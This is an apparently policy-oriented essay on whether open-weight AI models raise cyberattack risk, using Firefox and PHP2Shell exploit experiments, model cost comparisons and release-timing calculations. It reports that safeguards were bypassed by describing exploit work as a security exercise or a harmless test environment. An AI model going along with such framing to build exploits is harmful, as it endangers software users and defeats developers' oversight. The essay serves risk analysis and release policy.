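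Against the newest versions, the published fixes were not enough. The model also needed a flaw that nobody had published, and it found that flaw by itself in every attempt. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder.

Neither Z.ai nor any company hosting the model blocked the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, and a real attacker could do the same.

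Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on them. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open models. Anthropic's tests support their caution, because the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash chained two known Chrome flaws into an exploit for $20.40. The model worked for eight hours and needed 20 minutes of human attention. Anthropic's researchers had told it which flaws to use, whereas GLM-5.3 had to choose its own in Epoch AI's experiment.

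Mythos Preview had already written eight exploits from Firefox fixes in about 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*. It finished the first within an hour of the fix appearing, 18 days before Mozilla shipped the patched version. The median delay for the fixes Anthropic studied was 19 days. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, but a week is still much longer than Mythos Preview needed. Epoch AI's researchers worry more about routers and phones, where updates often take weeks or months.

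The Firefox exploits are still well short of elite exploits. They aren't zero-click, because the victim has to visit a page. The researchers showed that the exploits could steal files, but not that they could run arbitrary code on the machine or gain administrator privileges. Only the number of affected systems plausibly meets GovAI's definition, and that depends on how many Firefox users have the vulnerable version.

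### Hacktron's test of PHP2Shell

A small test by the security company Hacktron suggests the opposite. PHP2Shell works against a server without any action by a user, so in that respect it is closer to an elite exploit than the Firefox attacks are. But an exploit that works on one server usually needs changes to work on another. Hacktron gave five models the same working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a different server and retrieve a hidden item.

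| Model | Weights | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed | Succeeded | 3 hours 28 minutes | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Succeeded | 6 hours 10 minutes | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | Failed, but had an exploit that worked locally | More than 20 hours | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | Failed at the first stage | More than 20 hours | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Failed at the first stage | More than 18 hours | $120 |

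Kimi K3.1 Pro's failure is surprising because Ament and colleagues thought, based on early benchmark data, that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this sort of work. But Hacktron reports only one result per model on one target. Even if all five models were equally good and two succeeded, those two would be the closed ones one time in ten.

Hacktron also tried open models on other difficult exploits and found that they needed constant guidance. Hacktron suggests this could be one reason there was no convincing public evidence of large-scale PHP2Shell attacks by late October, since attackers mostly have access only to open models. However, a moderately skilled hacker might be able to provide some of the guidance these models need.

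The Firefox and PHP results may both be right. An attacker can practise on an exact copy of Firefox, but may not know how a remote server is configured and learns little from a failed attempt. GLM-5.3's exploit worked locally and failed remotely, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, open models may be more dangerous against products that are the same on every machine than against servers that are each configured differently.

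### Does one more release add much risk?

There is a good argument that publishing a model adds very little risk if existing open models are equally good at writing exploits, since hackers could use those instead. But similar scores on general benchmarks don't establish that the models are equal at writing exploits. The new model might also be much cheaper to run, which would let more hackers use it or let each of them make more attempts.

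The argument becomes misleading when many developers use it in turn. Suppose open models enable 10% of TA2 actors to write elite exploits, and five developers then each release a model that raises the share by three percentage points. Each increase is small, but the share is now 25%. Jackson and colleagues raised the same problem about one company's successive models. It is harder to solve when the models come from rival companies, because no single company is responsible for the total.

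If two developers publish equally dangerous models in the same week, each can excuse its release by correctly claiming that hackers would have had the other model anyway. But hackers would have had neither model if both developers had held back.

Comparing every release with a fixed baseline, such as the open models of a year earlier, would show the accumulated risk. But a developer that used only this baseline might withhold a useful model whose dangerous capabilities were already freely available elsewhere. It would be better to also compare each release with the open models available now. The fixed baseline shows whether open models as a group are approaching the bar, and the current one shows whether withholding this particular model would do any good. While open models are still below the bar, a developer should treat its own release as part of the group's progress towards it. Once several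 models above the bar are public, withholding another achieves much less.

### The case for open release

Open weights have benefits that don't depend on how dangerous the alternatives are. AISI notes that organisations can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on it not to change or disappear. A bank could use one to search its own software for flaws without showing the code to another company. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

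Open models are also cheaper. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, tested models on simulated network intrusions. An open model from DeepSeek met 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model met about 81%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. A run cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. Vals's chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, argues that low prices help companies test their own systems. Low prices also help attackers. A hacker with $10,000 could pay for more than 3,000 runs of DeepSeek's model at $3 each, but only about 200 of OpenAI's at $46.

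Many defenders also can't get the best closed models. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that attackers gained capable agents that nobody could monitor while defenders were denied Mythos. This is a good reason to give defenders more access, but developers could do that through vetting. Attackers have these unmonitored agents because companies published the weights of capable models.

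Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic cited in the same article, thinks his claim is overstated. The case shows that open models can help defenders in an emergency, but it doesn't show that they help defenders more than attackers.

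Keeping a model's weights closed doesn't prevent misuse either. Hackers largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America with help from models made by Anthropic, Moonshot and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), according to Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026). They got past some safeguards by telling the models that they were in a harmless test environment. The developer of a closed model can at least respond by improving the safeguards and banning the accounts.

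Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it gave selected security partners access first. It also delayed publishing the weights because of the cyber risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But it published them before the end of August, at most 17 days after announcing the model on the 14th. That is far less than the four-month head start in GovAI's survey.

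### Counting costs over 6 to 12 months

A developer also has to decide how far ahead to count the harm from a release. Halstead and Righetti recommend that developers designing capability thresholds consider expected costs over a period of up to about 6 to 12 months. A period this short can make sense even though the weights stay public permanently, because the release makes a difference only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. If open models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months, a frontier developer that published its weights would give hackers the capability about that much earlier.

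Suppose a developer's model meets the bar six months before any rival's, and a rival will publish an equally capable model as soon as it has one. If GovAI's estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion a year in extra expected damage is right, and the damage is spread evenly over time, having the capability six months earlier adds $0.5 billion to $5 billion in expected damage.

The period still has to be longer than the developer's lead. If hackers need three months to write an elite exploit, attacks would start three months after this release, or nine months after it if hackers had to wait for the rival's model. The extra damage therefore occurs between three and nine months after release. A developer that stopped counting after six months would include only half of it, $0.25 billion to $2.5 billion. Counting for 12 months would include all of it, but the developer would have to subtract the damage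 the rival's model would have caused anyway. Otherwise, the total would be too high, at $0.75 billion to $7.5 billion.

The answer also depends on whether the rivals publish their weights. If they reach the bar after six months but keep their models behind strong safeguards, and nobody publishes the weights of an equivalent model until a year after the first release, the extra damage lasts from the third month to the fifteenth. Even a 12-month period would miss a quarter of it.

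The first release might make rivals publish sooner, because they could learn from the open model or decide that holding back no longer achieves anything. Some of the harm from their models would then be a result of the first release, so its developer shouldn't subtract all of that harm.

Instead of publishing the weights now or keeping them private for good, the developer could wait six months and give vetted defenders access in the meantime. This could avoid the extra $0.5 billion to $5 billion in expected damage, but it would delay the other benefits of open weights by six months. If rivals also waited, no equivalent model would be public by then, and releasing the weights would still carry nearly the full marginal risk. The developer would have to repeat the calculation with a new estimate of its rivals' plans.
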